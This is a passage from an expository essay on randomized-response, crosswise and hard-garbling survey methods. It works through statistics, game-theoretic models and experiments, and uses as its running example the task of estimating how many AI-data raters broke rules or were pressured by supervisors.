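The answers don't show whether the cheaters broke the rule. If none of them did, the true rate is 10%, and if all of them did, it is 30%. The running example has exactly 40 rule-breakers, and it would produce these data if all 40 followed the survey's instructions and 80 rule-keepers refused to say "yes." The surveyor has to report the whole range because she sees only the "yes" rates. Clark and Desharnais warn against using γ to correct the estimate of π, because no method can reveal the true behavior of people who always say "no."

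The range is imprecise in a workforce this small. If we treat the 400 as a random sample, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for the lower limit of 10%, 15 for the upper limit of 30%, and 11 for the estimated 20% share of cheaters, so that share is less than two standard errors from zero. Forced rates of 0.25 and 0.75 would cut its standard error to about 5 points. Clark and Desharnais calculate that, with those rates and 1,000 respondents, a test would detect 10% cheating more than 90% of the time. But even with 100,000 respondents, it would miss 1% cheating about 10% of the time.

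Clark and Desharnais also tried the method on 1,000 simulated people, of whom 3.7% followed the instructions and had the trait and 9.9% cheated. The estimates were 3.5% and 8.9%. Only 473 people answered "yes", though the device alone should have produced 500 "yes" answers even if nobody had the trait. Because the cheaters outnumbered those who admitted the trait, Clark and Desharnais would call such data "hopelessly contaminated" and discard it. When the share of cheaters is small compared with π, they recommend reporting both.

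The calculation assumes that both groups have the same share of cheaters, but the different odds may make those shares differ. In the raters' example, a "yes" is five times as likely from an obedient rule-breaker as from an obedient rule-keeper when the forced rate is 0.2, but only twice as likely when it is 0.5. Raters in the first group therefore have less protection and may cheat more. Suppose that 20% of the first group and 10% of the second always say "no," and that obedient rule-breakers make up 10% of each group. The estimated share of cheaters would then be about 7%, when the average is 15%. Clark and Desharnais recognize that extreme odds could make cheating depend on the odds, and they advise using a large sample so that both rates can stay close to one half.

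Three other kinds of behavior get past the method:

- **Always saying "yes."** Such a rater gives the same answers as an obedient rule-breaker, so 5% of them add five points to π. Clark and Desharnais assume that these people are rare enough to ignore. That may be reasonable for a survey about private sexual behavior, but it's a poor assumption for a workforce that wants a high figure.
- **Answering at random.** The calculation assigns half of these raters to the obedient rule-breakers and half to the cheaters. If a fifth of the workforce tosses a coin and 10% broke the rule, it reports 18% obedient rule-breakers and 10% cheaters, though nobody is always saying "no."
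- **Obeying the device but lying about the truth.** A rule-breaker may say "yes" whenever the device demands it and deny the behavior whenever the device asks for the truth. Her answers follow the same pattern as an obedient rule-keeper's, and the method counts her as one.

The last of these means that even the upper limit of 30% holds only if nobody lies in this way. Clark and Desharnais distinguish cheating, which is disobeying the device, from lying, which is answering contrary to fact, and their test is designed to detect cheating.

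### A device that should always give 50%

Warner's design allows a simpler check of whether people follow the instructions. If respondents are equally likely to be given the sensitive statement or its opposite, half of them should say "yes" whatever the true prevalence, so these odds are useless for estimating prevalence but can reveal disobedience. Chuang, Dupas and colleagues proposed this consistency test in *Sex, lies, and measurement* (2021) and used it in a study of sexual and reproductive health in Cameroon.

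The World Bank blog post *Sex, Lies, and Measurement*, by the economist Berk Özler, summarizes the results. The test covered four statements about sexual behavior, and the "yes" rates for all four were far below 50%. The highest was 36% on average, or 38% when respondents filled in the answers themselves. If everyone who disobeyed said "no," a rate of 36% would mean that 28% of respondents disobeyed, which is the smallest share that could produce that rate. In the one-die design, that share of self-protective answers would make the estimate about zero when the true rate is 10%.

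The researchers compared these answers with what the same people said when asked directly. Most of the shortfall came from respondents who denied the behavior under direct questioning. This group includes, in unknown proportions, people who would not confess falsely and people who did not trust the procedure to hide a true confession. Among those who had openly admitted to sex without a condom, 58% said "yes" when using the device, significantly more than the expected 50%, so disobedience produced extra "yes" answers as well as missing ones.

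Chuang and colleagues also tested the list experiment, another indirect method. It asks people only how many statements on a list are true for them, and a randomly chosen group gets a list with an extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates how common the sensitive behavior is. In Côte d'Ivoire, they gave each group two lists per sensitive question and put the sensitive statement on a different list for each group. The two estimates should agree, apart from sampling error, but they differed significantly on five of the 12 sensitive questions among women and four among men.

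The 50% test can show that randomized response failed but not that it worked, although Özler calls it both necessary and sufficient. A result far from 50% shows failure, but people who answer by coin toss pass the test, as does a group whose false "yes" and "no" answers balance. So does a rule-breaker who lets the device pick the statement but answers as if she had kept the rule. *Lies in disguise* (Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 2025) compared survey answers from Ugandan businesses with tax records and found that standard consistency checks, including the kind Chuang and colleagues proposed, did not reliably catch misreporting.

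The test also uses up respondents. If a vendor assigned 100 of its 400 raters to the even-odds device, the "yes" rate would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. The vendor could probably detect disobedience as widespread as in Cameroon. If only 10% of raters always said "no," the expected rate would be 45%, one standard error below 50%, and the vendor would usually miss the disobedience.

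### Patterns across several questions

A survey with several sensitive questions can also provide evidence of self-protective answers, because people who protect themselves on one question may do so on all of them. In the Dutch benefits survey, 288 of the 870 respondents said "no" to all five questions. If the answers to different questions were unrelated, the "yes" rates would imply only about 244 such people.

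Cruyff and colleagues built a model around this kind of surplus. It assumes that a share θ of respondents answer "no" to everything and that the rest obey the dice. Among the obedient, the number of rules each person actually broke follows a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of separate events. The known odds of the dice convert that number into the number of "yes" answers. If Q(k) is the resulting chance that an obedient person gives k "yes" answers, the overall chance is

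(1 − θ)Q(0) + θ for k = 0, and (1 − θ)Q(k) for k from 1 to 5.

The researchers then find the values of θ and the Poisson mean that best fit the observed counts. They also let θ vary with how much each person trusted and understood the dice, which they measured with separate questions.

No individual answer shows whether a "no" was honest, so the estimator relies heavily on the assumed Poisson distribution. Cruyff and colleagues checked how well it approximates five independent kinds of rule-breaking with unequal rates. The exact calculation put 72.5% of people at zero offenses, fairly close to the 74.0% from the Poisson approximation. But both figures treat the offenses as independent. If people who break one rule tend to break others, more people will have broken none than the Poisson distribution predicts, and the model may wrongly count some of them as self-protectors. The same could happen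 with raters, since someone who lets an AI write the ratings may also be more likely to skip fact-checks.

The model also requires an assumption about how many self-protectors broke the rule. Cruyff and colleagues assume that the chance of protecting oneself doesn't depend on guilt. In the earlier two-group example, the 20% who always said "no" would then have broken the rule as often as the 80% who followed the instructions. Since 10 of every 80 in that larger group had broken it, the assumption narrows the range of 10% to 30% to a single estimate of 12.5%. This estimate is too low if rule-breakers are more likely to protect themselves. Cruyff and colleagues cite a study that let self-protection depend on both guilt and the sensitivity of the question, and that found no compelling evidence that this described the data better. This gives the simpler model some support in benefit surveys,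 but raters whose jobs are at risk might behave differently.

### Random answers in the crosswise model

The crosswise model's answers are neutral, but some people still pick the one that seems safer, and others answer at random. The extended crosswise model splits the sample to look for the first problem.

Suppose half of the raters consider whether their mother was born between January and March, and the other half whether she was born between April and December. The chance of a "yes" is 25% in the first group and 75% in the second. If 10% of raters broke the rule and everyone follows the instructions, 30% of the first group say "different" and 30% of the second say "same." These two rates should be equal, whatever the true prevalence is.

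If 10% of the raters always say "different," the rates become 37% and 27%, and the 10-point gap equals the share of these raters. If 20% instead answer at random, both rates rise to 34%. The test doesn't detect this because the rates still match, and the estimate is 18%. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* describes this problem and proposes an additional question to address it.

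The added question has the same format, but the researchers know the right answer for each person. They suggest making the first statement about whether a picture of a street contains a bicycle. The second is about whether a number that the respondent has just memorized from a list of five appears in a second list. The researchers know whether it does because they put either all five numbers or none of them in the second list. People who answer at random are right half the time, so the share of random answerers, g, is twice the error rate. If 40 of the 400 raters get it wrong, an estimated 20% answered at random. The corrected prevalence is then (π̂ − g/2)/(1 − g), which brings the 18% back to 10%.

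The researchers applied a version of this correction to four surveys of doping among elite athletes. The matching rates differed significantly in all four, and the researchers estimated that 9% to 13% of athletes always chose "different." The table shows the estimated share who had doped in the past year.

| Survey | Athletes | Uncorrected | Corrected for always saying "different" | Also corrected for random answers |
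|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 354 | 16.6% | 13.0% | 9.8% |
| B | 325 | 37.4% | 35.7% | 30.6% |
| C | 915 | 25.1% | 21.3% | 17.6% |
| D | 813 | 16.1% | 12.9% | 12.4% |

Each correction lowers every estimate, and together they reduce the estimates by 18% to 41%. The 95% confidence interval for survey A's final estimate runs from 0% to 22%, so that estimate is imprecise even with 354 respondents.

The control question in these surveys asked whether the athlete was licensed, but some athletes did not know that their sports association had licensed them. Doubling the error rate would therefore have overstated random answering. The researchers removed everyone who got the question wrong, which lowered the estimate for survey A from 13.0% to 11.4%. They attributed this drop to random answerers. Since an equal number of random answerers should have passed by luck, they subtracted the same amount again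 to reach 9.8%. This correction works only if athletes who did not know about their license were as likely to dope as the others.

Some separate evidence points to careless answering. In all four surveys, athletes who finished quickly had higher estimated doping rates than those who took longer. Random answering would produce this pattern, but fast and slow respondents may also differ in other ways. In earlier studies that asked people directly whether they had answered a crosswise question at random, between 2% and 19% said they had.

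The correction can't be checked against the same data, because the model with both kinds of disobedience fits the observed answers perfectly whatever share of random answerers the researchers enter. It also assumes that people are as careless with the sensitive question as with the control question, but they may pay less attention to a pointless question about a bicycle than to one about doping. The researchers simulated this case with a true prevalence of 10%, where 20% of respondents answered the control question at random and 5% to 15% did so on the sensitive one. The corrected estimates were too low by 2.6 to 7.5 percentage points on average, so in the worst case the average estimate was only a quarter of the true prevalence.

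## Whether a pressured respondent has reason to answer truthfully

Economists have studied how respondents disobey the die by treating the survey as a game. A rater picks her answer knowing that someone, perhaps her manager, may see it and draw conclusions about her. She benefits from being honest or from getting a complaint heard, but she is worse off if the observer suspects her. The suspicion a "yes" attracts depends on who else says "yes," so her best answer depends on how she expects the other raters to answer.

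### When a dislike of lying is enough

Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, model a respondent who dislikes lying but also dislikes being taken for someone with the sensitive trait. Telling the truth is worth t to her. If the observer were certain that she had the trait, it would cost her c, and partial suspicion costs proportionally less. When the truthful answer is "yes," she gives it only if

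t ≥ c × (belief after a "yes" − belief after a "no").

Suppose that certain exposure as a rule-breaker would cost a rater the equivalent of $1,000. If everyone obeys the cards, the manager's belief that she broke the rule is 25% after a "yes" and 3.6% after a "no," so a truthful "yes" costs her about $214. Under direct questioning, a truthful "yes" would cost her at least $900, because it would prove that she broke the rule, while a "no" would leave the manager's belief at 10% or less. With the cards, a rater therefore has reason to answer truthfully if she values honesty at more than $214.

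Raters who kept the rule face the same $214 cost when they draw a spade, because their truthful answer to "I have never let an AI write my ratings" is also "yes." The method depends on truthful answers from them as much as from raters who broke the rule.

Blume and colleagues assume that the observer initially thinks the respondent is equally likely to have the trait or not. The difference in belief is then 2p − 1 for p above 1/2. Truth-telling by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own answer, if p lies between (1 − t/c)/2 and (1 + t/c)/2. A respondent who cares a quarter as much about honesty as about avoiding exposure (t/c = 1/4) would tell the truth only if p is 0.625 or less. If only 10% of people have the trait, the same respondent would tell the truth at a p of up to about 0.78, because a single answer then moves the observer's belief less.

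A larger sample can have a similar effect. Suppose the observer initially considers every prevalence from 0 to 100% equally likely, and p = 0.75. With a single respondent, the difference in belief is 50 points. In a very large survey, it averages about 35 points because the observer learns the prevalence from everyone else's answers.

These figures hold only if the penalty is proportional to suspicion. If a manager dismissed anyone whose chance of guilt was above 20%, a rater who answered "yes" with p = 0.75 would be dismissed just as if they had signed a confession. The surveyor would have to lower p to about 0.69 to bring the rater's chance of guilt below the manager's threshold.

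A QuantEcon lecture on the method describes an earlier and more general analysis by Lars Ljungqvist, from 1993, which allows the harm to a respondent to rise with suspicion in any pattern. Each respondent has a "truth border," the combinations of the two beliefs at which she is indifferent between a truthful "yes" and a false "no." The surveyor looks for the most precise design that lies within everyone's border, so the respondent least willing to tell the truth determines how much noise is added to everyone's answers. If one of 400 raters cared only 5% as much about honesty as about avoiding exposure, p would have to fall to about 0.57 to keep that rater truthful. The standard error would then rise to about 18 points, so the surveyor would do better to let that rater lie.

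Ljungqvist's approach also shows that a design can seem safe before the draw but still give respondents a reason to lie after it. Suppose a device tells nine raters in ten to say "no" and the tenth to answer truthfully. A rule-breaker may accept a 10% chance of having to expose herself when she agrees to take part. But if the device then tells her to answer truthfully, a "yes" exposes her with certainty, and she can avoid that by lying.

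The design with a third of forced "yes" answers has a related weakness. A "yes" leaves the belief at 25%, as with the cards, but a "no" lowers it to zero. Some raters may mind any suspicion at all, so that going from 0 to 4% hurts them as much as going from 4% to 16%. The harm is then proportional to the square root of the belief. For a rule-breaker who feels this way, the extra harm from a truthful "yes" over a false "no" is 50% of the harm of certain exposure under the forced "yes" design. With the cards it is 31%, because a "no" still leaves a little suspicion. If she values honesty at 40% of the harm of certain exposure, she tells the truth with the cards and lies under the forced "yes" design, even though that design looked more precise for the same protection.

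### Different outcomes from the same motives

Even when truth-telling is an equilibrium, it may not be the only one. Suppose every rater values honesty at $300 and exposure still costs $1,000. If all of them expect the others to obey the cards, a truthful "yes" costs $214 and they all give it. Now suppose they expect a third of the rule-keepers who draw a spade to say "no." The probability that a "yes" came from a rule-breaker then rises to 33%, and a truthful "yes" costs about $300. Raters are now indifferent between obeying and refusing, and the survey's estimate of prevalence would be −5%. If they expect any more refusals, a "yes" costs more than honesty is worth to them, and those who were still obeying have reason to stop. Everyone may end up saying "no," which remains an equilibrium as long as anyone seeing a stray "yes" would think it at least 40% likely to come from a rule-breaker.

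Blume and colleagues also find both truthful and untruthful equilibria in their model, and they warn against judging randomized response by whether it yields more admissions. The model also has equilibria in which many respondents lie but the answers still carry some information, so a higher number of admissions need not come from truthful answers.

They also find that randomizing can be worse than asking directly. In their model, if t/c is between 1/2 and 1, people with the trait admit it under direct questioning with probability 2 − c/t, so three-quarters of them do at a ratio of 0.8. Once the ratio exceeds about 0.743, where about 65% would admit the trait, a direct question reveals more about the respondent than randomized response does with full honesty. So a vendor asking about a minor lapse, such as taking a long break, might as well ask directly.

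### Why the die may protect nobody

Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, are much more pessimistic about randomized response in workplaces where people fear retaliation. They argue that, in theory, it is "strategically equivalent to direct elicitation" there, so it does no better than asking directly.

To see why, suppose the question is instead "My supervisor has told me to approve answers I had not checked," and that this is true of 40 of the 400 raters. Each rater rolls one die and says "yes" on a one, "no" on a six and the truth otherwise. If everyone follows these rules, about 33 of the pressured raters and 60 of the others say "yes," so about 36% of the "yes" answers come from pressured raters.

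But an unpressured rater who rolls a one gains nothing for herself by saying "yes." She risks retaliation and may set off an investigation of a supervisor who did nothing wrong. Nobody can see the die, so she says "no." If half of the 60 such raters do this, 53% of "yes" answers come from pressured raters. If all 60 do, every "yes" comes from a pressured rater.

The pressured raters can work this out too. A rater who would have complained only if the forced answers hid her complaint now says "no." Another who wants her complaint on record whatever the risk says "yes," even if she rolls a six. The die no longer affects anyone's answer, so each pressured rater has the same choice as without it, between an exposed "yes" and a safe "no." If 20 of them would have complained openly, 20 complain now, and a surveyor who applies the die's estimator to those 20 "yes" answers gets −17.5%.

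The two theories differ over whether people with nothing to report have any reason to follow the instructions. In Blume and colleagues' theory, respondents follow them because they dislike lying. Without that dislike, or some other taste for following instructions, the protection disappears. A dislike of lying also gives less support to the forced-response design than to Warner's. In Warner's design, a respondent who follows the instructions, draws a spade and says "yes" is telling the truth about the statement on her card. In the forced-response design, an unpressured rater who says "yes" because she rolled a one is saying something false about her supervisor.

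Real people are not quite so calculating, and randomized response worked better in Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory experiments than they had predicted. They nevertheless conclude in the 2019 version of their paper that organizations can't use it systematically. A worker who takes the same survey every few months has time to learn that answering "no" is always safer, or to hear it from colleagues.

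A rater's supervisor can also tell her how to answer. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, point out that managers could instruct employees how to answer a list experiment so as to incriminate nobody. The instruction is even simpler with a die, since a supervisor need only order the team to say "no" whatever they roll. A rater whose "yes" leaks then can't excuse it by saying she rolled a one, because she was told to ignore the die. The supervisor doesn't need to see individual answers. If a team of ten produces any "yes", he knows someone disobeyed and can cut the whole team's hours.

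One possible solution is to change the survey so that obeying the randomizing device is in the respondent's interest. Flannery (2018), in *A new methodology for surveys and its application to forced response*, proposes a version in which obeying is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever other people do. This version changes what respondents know about which answer links them to the stigma. A respondent who cannot tell which answer is incriminating has no obviously safe answer to give. Flannery also proposes restrictions on this information, because the researcher could exploit it. The equivalence with direct questioning therefore applies to the usual designs, but not to every survey that uses chance.

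### Letting the system add the noise

In hard garbling, the survey system adds the noise after the respondent has answered. The rater gives the answer she intends to report, "yes" or "no." The system records every "yes" as "yes," but it also records a share g of the "no" answers as "yes." Boudreau and colleagues call the older methods soft garbling because those methods rely on the respondent to produce the noise.

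If a share i of raters intend to say "yes," the recorded rate is i + (1 − i)g. Solving for i gives the estimator:

intended rate = (recorded rate − g) / (1 − g).

Suppose all 40 pressured raters report and g = 0.2. The system records their 40 "yes" answers and turns about 72 of the other 360 answers into "yes." The recorded rate is 112 out of 400, or 28%, and the estimate is (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80 = 10%.

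An observer who sees one recorded "yes" should believe that it reflects a real report with probability

m = i / (i + (1 − i)g).

With i = 0.1 and g = 0.2, m is 0.1/0.28, or 36%. A recorded "no" is always a real "no."

Statistically, hard garbling is a forced "yes" design with a = 1 and b = g. With g = 1/3, it has the same odds and precision as the design with a third of forced "yes" answers. But under hard garbling, the raters cannot withhold the extra "yes" answers, because the system adds them. With g = 1/5, if all 400 raters obey a supervisor's order to say "no", the system still records about 80 complaints. If a rater defies the order, their complaint can pass for one of those 80.

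The table gives m for different values of g and different shares of raters who intend to report. The last column is the standard error when the vendor surveys all 400 raters and 10% intend to report.

| Share of "no" answers changed | 1% intend to report | 10% intend to report | 50% intend to report | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.01 | 50% | 92% | 99% | 0.5 points |
| g = 0.2 | 5% | 36% | 83% | 2.4 points |
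| g = 0.5 | 2% | 18% | 67% | 4.7 points |

Hard garbling protects raters most when hardly anyone reports. If g = 0.2 and only four of the 400 raters report, each recorded "yes" has a 5% chance of being real, so the first people to report are the best protected. With the die, by contrast, a rater who expects her colleagues to stay silent has good reason to stay silent too, because her "yes" would stand alone.

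The system can also reduce the noise it adds by selecting exactly 80 of the 400 raters in advance, rather than making a separate random choice for each answer. It then records "yes" for all 80, whatever they say. This "blocked" garbling lowers the standard error from 2.4 points to about 0.75, according to Boudreau and colleagues' formula. They also consider blocking within each team, for example by selecting two people in every ten, which makes estimates about individual teams more precise.

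Blocking, which fixes how many answers in each group are randomly set to "yes" (a complaint), weakens protection if records leak, as they acknowledge. If two answers in a team of ten are set to "yes," three recorded complaints prove that at least one is real. If each answer instead had an independent one-in-five chance of being set to "yes," three or more complaints would appear about a third of the time even if nobody complained. Blocking by team would also help a supervisor who has ordered everyone to say "no," since he could check whether the total was exactly two. For raters who fear their own supervisor, independent choices or blocks across the whole workforce seem safer.

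### When a victim reports

Boudreau and colleagues work out when a victim of harassment would report under hard garbling, and the same calculation applies to a rater whose supervisor told her to skip checks. Let B be the satisfaction she gets from speaking up, and S the value she places on the results of a recorded complaint, such as an investigation or a better policy. She believes the record will leak with probability q and that a leak would do her harm K(m), which rises with the suspicion m.

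If she says "yes," she expects B + S − qK(m). If she says "no," the system may still record a complaint, so she expects g(S − qK(m)). She therefore reports if

B + (1 − g)(S − qK(m)) ≥ 0.

Garbling affects this condition in two ways. It lowers m, so a recorded complaint is less dangerous. It also makes silence less safe, because a silent rater still has a probability g of having a complaint recorded. The factor 1 − g represents this second effect.

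Suppose B = 2, S = 2 and the expected harm from retaliation, qK(m), is 10m, in arbitrary units. Under direct questioning, m is 1 and reporting is worth 2 + 2 − 10 = −6 to a pressured rater, so she stays silent. With g = 0.2 and all 40 pressured raters reporting, m is 0.36 and the left side of the condition is about 0.7, so she reports.

With g = 0.1, only about 27 of the 40 report, because that many real complaints raise m to 42%, where the rest gain nothing by reporting. All 40 would report once g reached about 0.15, and raising it further would add noise without producing more reports. Less noise would be needed if the raters had more trust that their answers would stay private. If they thought a leak only half as likely, a g of about 0.03 would be enough.

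In this model, a leak can occur even if the records stay secret. If a supervisor has to attend a training course after the survey, he can infer that someone complained. Boudreau and colleagues therefore regard leaks as unavoidable in any organization that acts on the reports it receives.

The estimator measures intended reports, which may still be fewer than the true number of cases. If ten of the 40 pressured raters are too frightened to report even under hard garbling, the estimate is 7.5%, and the missing ten can't be detected from the data. Boudreau and colleagues treat such a figure as an undercount because they assume that nobody reports harassment that didn't happen.

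### What raters have to believe

Hard garbling requires more trust in the operator than rolling a die does, because the rater gives her true answer to an interviewer or a program and relies on them to garble it and discard the original. If the vendor runs the survey, its software could store both the true and the garbled answer. At GlobalLogic, where a team leader got into a private union chat, raters would have had little reason to believe the vendor's assurance that the true answers were discarded.

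Boudreau and colleagues accept this drawback. They think hard garbling suits organizations where an outside party can build a reputation over time, and say randomized response may be preferable in a one-off survey by people the respondents don't know.

The people who might retaliate also have to understand the method. A supervisor who mistakes every recorded "yes" for a real complaint may punish all 112 raters in the example, including 72 who never complained. A rater who expects this isn't protected by the fact that only 36% of the recorded "yes" answers are real complaints.

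Respondents also may not weigh the odds as the model assumes. Hard garbling did increase reports of harassment in a Bangladeshi garment company, but workers may have been responding to the reassuring explanation that came with it. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a plan for a further trial in which the security assurances are as similar as possible for garbled and direct questions. The trial would also compare garbling rates of 1% and 20%. If 2% of workers intend to report, a recorded "yes" is real 67% of the time at the lower rate and 9% at the higher one, so workers who follow the model should report more at 20%. If workers report equally often at both rates, they may value any deniability, however small, or find the probabilities hard to follow, or expect that anyone who obtained the records would know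 about the garbling but not the rate.

Garbling also has a downside for people who have nothing to report or prefer to keep quiet. For example, it may record a complaint against a supervisor under the name of a rater who is on good terms with him. The trial plan includes asking workers which method and garbling rate they would choose for themselves.

### False accusations and how hard to act

In Boudreau and colleagues' model, a rater with nothing to report would not accuse a supervisor, because a false complaint risks retaliation and may lead to a pointless investigation. But a rater with a grudge, or a stake in a dispute over working conditions, may make a false accusation anyway. Suppose that all 40 pressured raters report, and 18 of the 360 unpressured raters falsely accuse their supervisors. With g = 0.2, the estimated share of pressured raters is 14.5% instead of 10%, because the estimator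 corrects for the complaints that the system added but not for those that raters made falsely. Only 32% of recorded "yes" answers then come from pressured raters.

This problem may not affect a comparison between two survey methods. If the same 18 people would also make false accusations under direct questioning, they raise both estimates and cancel out of the difference. If deniability tempts them to make false accusations, the difference includes those accusations, and a surveyor could mistake them for more honest reporting. To check for false reports, the 2025 trial plan includes a question about fatal accidents at the workers' firm, and the researchers can compare the answers with newspaper reports.

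Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2018), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyze what an organization should do with complaints it can't verify. Their model has a principal who can intervene, an agent who may misbehave and a monitor who may report the agent. For AI raters, these could be the client company, a supervisor and a rater. The supervisor moves first and can threaten to punish the rater if the client intervenes.

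Suppose the client audits a supervisor's work only when a rater complains. An audit then proves that the rater complained, so the supervisor can threaten to punish the rater if one occurs. If the threat works, nobody complains, no audit follows and he never has to punish anyone. A client that responds too strongly to complaints therefore stops receiving them. The lack of complaints may look like good conduct, even though the supervisor is still telling raters to skip checks.

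The client can make threats harder to sustain by sometimes auditing without a complaint. If it acts on every recorded "yes" under hard garbling with g = 0.2, a fifth of silent raters will also set off an audit. If the supervisor punishes raters after every audit, he will then punish some who obeyed him. His threat also gives raters less reason to stay silent, because a silent rater still faces a fifth of a complainant's risk of punishment. To deter complaints as well as before, he has to make the punishment 25% harsher. He may be unable to do that if he needs those raters to meet his targets.

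The same noise limits what the client can fairly do to a supervisor. Acting on a recorded "yes" that is real 36% of the time is worthwhile only if the benefit when the complaint is real is at least 1.8 times the harm when it isn't. Extra checks on a sample of the team's ratings could easily meet that standard, but dismissing the supervisor would not. A harsh response would also give the supervisor more reason to retaliate and a malicious rater more reason to invent a complaint.

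An organization can still start collecting complaints before it can exclude false ones. Boudreau and colleagues, drawing on Chassang and Padró i Miquel's analysis, argue that getting people to complain is a necessary first step, even if false reports later become a problem. This seems right for raters as long as the organization's early responses to complaints are mild and reversible.

### What this means for different raters

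The red-teamer whose boss hinted that the defenders should win resembles the victim in Boudreau and colleagues' model. B and S are positive for her, so garbling can give her enough reason to answer truthfully. If a die did the garbling, her protection would depend on her colleagues' willingness to make false reports.

But hard garbling can't lower suspicion that already exists. If the boss thinks there is a 50% chance that she would complain, a recorded "yes" with g = 0.2 raises his belief to 83%. Even with g close to 1, his belief would stay at about 50%. In a small team where he gave the hint to one person, she has very little protection.

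For the contractor who lets an AI write his ratings, B is zero and S is negative, so the condition for reporting fails at every g below 1. Only a dislike of lying could make him answer truthfully. Garbling means that a weaker dislike can be enough. With g = 0.2 and all the other rule-breakers reporting, his loss from a truthful "yes" is 29% of the loss from certain exposure, compared with at least 90% under direct questioning. He may also worry that a "yes" will lead to stricter auditing for everyone, but among 400 raters his answer raises the expected estimate by only a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 25 points in a team of four. In a large workforce, a mild dislike of lying might therefore be enough, although a contractor who has been passing off an AI's ratings as his own may not have one.

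Neither method gives a rater who wants a high figure a reason to say "no," but hard garbling reduces how much such a rater can inflate it. Under hard garbling, an unpressured rater who always says "yes" adds one person to the estimated number of pressured raters, compared with 1.25 in the one-die design.

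## Controlled experiments on how respondents use the device

The theories differ on whether people with nothing to hide will give an answer that looks bad. Ordinary surveys rarely settle this, because the researcher seldom knows who has the sensitive trait. In an experiment, the researcher can assign the trait, set the penalty for exposure and see who lies.

### Warner's survey played for money

Blume and colleagues recruited 304 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Half played respondents and half played interviewers, and a computer paired them at random in each of 40 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a square or a triangle with equal probability and showed the shape only to the respondent. The square served as the sensitive trait. In some sessions the computer always asked whether it had selected a triangle, which is direct questioning. In the others it asked about the triangle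 60% of the time and the square 40%. The interviewer saw the answer but not which question the respondent had received.

The experiment modeled stigma as a deduction from the respondent's pay. After each answer, the interviewer estimated the probability of a square, under a payment rule that rewarded sincere estimates. The respondent lost 200 units of experimental currency if the interviewer was certain of a square, and 100 if the interviewer thought it 50% likely. A truthful answer earned the respondent 50 units in half the sessions and 25 in the rest, which was a quarter or an eighth of the largest deduction.

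With those payoffs, the researchers' model predicts that direct answers will reveal nothing. With randomized questions, the model allows an equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth, but only at the higher reward. Most of the randomized questions were about the triangle, so "no" was the incriminating answer because it suggested a square.

The table covers the last 20 rounds, when behavior had largely settled. The estimated shares of respondents who had a square come from applying the usual formulas to the answers Blume and colleagues report. The true share was 50%.

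| Method and reward for truth | Truthful answers, square | Truthful answers, triangle | Estimated share with a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 50 units | 37% | 98% | 19% |
| Direct, 25 units | 19% | 98% | 10% |
| Randomized, 50 units | 89% | 90% | about 8% |
| Randomized, 25 units | 79% | 84% | about −29% |

Randomization made respondents with a square far more honest than direct questioning did, but its estimates were worse because they magnified the remaining lies. If everyone had told the truth, half the answers in the randomized sessions would have been "no." The actual share was about 41.5% at the higher reward and just over 34% at the lower one. With 60–40 odds, the estimator multiplies any shortfall by five, whereas direct questioning doesn't magnify lies in this way.

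In nearly all the lies in the randomized sessions, respondents said "yes" when the truthful answer was "no." When the truthful answer was "yes," respondents gave it at least 93% of the time, including when they had a square and were asked about the square. When the truthful answer was "no," 84% of respondents with a square and 78% of those with a triangle gave it at the higher reward, compared with 67% and 63% at the lower reward. Respondents with a triangle, who had nothing to hide, therefore lied in this way slightly more often than those with a square, and the triangle group's lies account for about half of the error in the estimates.

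At the higher reward, these refusals lost money on average. Interviewers put the chance of a square at 63% after a "no" and 46% after a "yes," so saying "no" cost about 34 units, while the truth paid 50. But interviewers' beliefs varied a lot, and a respondent could easily have overestimated the cost of saying "no." Under direct questioning, by contrast, over a third of respondents admitted to a square even though doing so cost about 82 units and the reward was still 50. Blume and colleagues suggest that people brought their own dislike of lying into the laboratory.

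In an extra session, the odds were reversed, so that 60% of the questions were about the square and "yes" became the incriminating answer. The reward for truth was 25 units. Respondents with a square who drew the question about it said "yes" 44% of the time, compared with 93% when "yes" was the safe answer. They were avoiding the incriminating answer, whether it was "yes" or "no". Overall, respondents with a triangle said "yes" slightly more often than those with a square, about 32% of the time against 29%. These figures are rough because they come from a single session.

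Blume and colleagues had also expected randomized answers to carry more information about each respondent than direct answers, but they carried less. On their scale, 0 bits means that an answer reveals nothing about the shape, and 1 bit means that it reveals the shape for certain. At the higher reward, direct answers carried 0.173 bits and randomized ones 0.026. But a device with 60–40 odds can carry at most 0.029 bits even when everyone tells the truth, so this result is due more to the chosen odds than to lying. With the pack of cards, fully honest answers would carry about 0.19 bits, though the weaker protection might also have led to fewer honest answers.

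### When an innocent answer looks like an admission

The respondents with triangles behaved much like the innocent people that John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) studied in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*. The paper reports nine experiments, numbered 1 to 6 with some split into A and B. Randomized response should make people more willing to admit things, but in Studies 1 to 4, 5A and 6 it gave lower estimates than direct questioning.

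In Studies 1, 3, 4B and 5A, the randomized estimates were both lower and less accurate than the direct ones, and Studies 3 to 6 produced negative randomized estimates. A lower estimate is not always less accurate, since false positives can push a direct estimate too high. To judge accuracy, a researcher needs to know what people really did. Blume and colleagues, describing a 2013 version of this work, say the researchers observed the sensitive trait without the participants' knowledge. That makes the trait more natural than an assigned square.

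John and colleagues attribute the problem to respondents' worry that others will take an innocuous answer for an admission. An innocent person who is asked directly doesn't have this worry, because "no" is both true and safe. The device creates the worry by sometimes requiring her to give the answer a guilty person would give.

When a trait is rare, most people whose truthful answer seems incriminating don't have the trait. Suppose the 400 raters draw cards and refuse incriminating answers as often as the more honest randomized group in Pittsburgh did. About 20 of the 90 rule-keepers who draw a spade would withhold a truthful "yes," and so would about 5 of the 30 rule-breakers who draw another suit. The estimated share of rule-breakers would be around −2.5%. Four-fifths of the missing answers would come from rule-keepers, so a vendor that reassured only the rule-breakers would leave most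 of the error in place.

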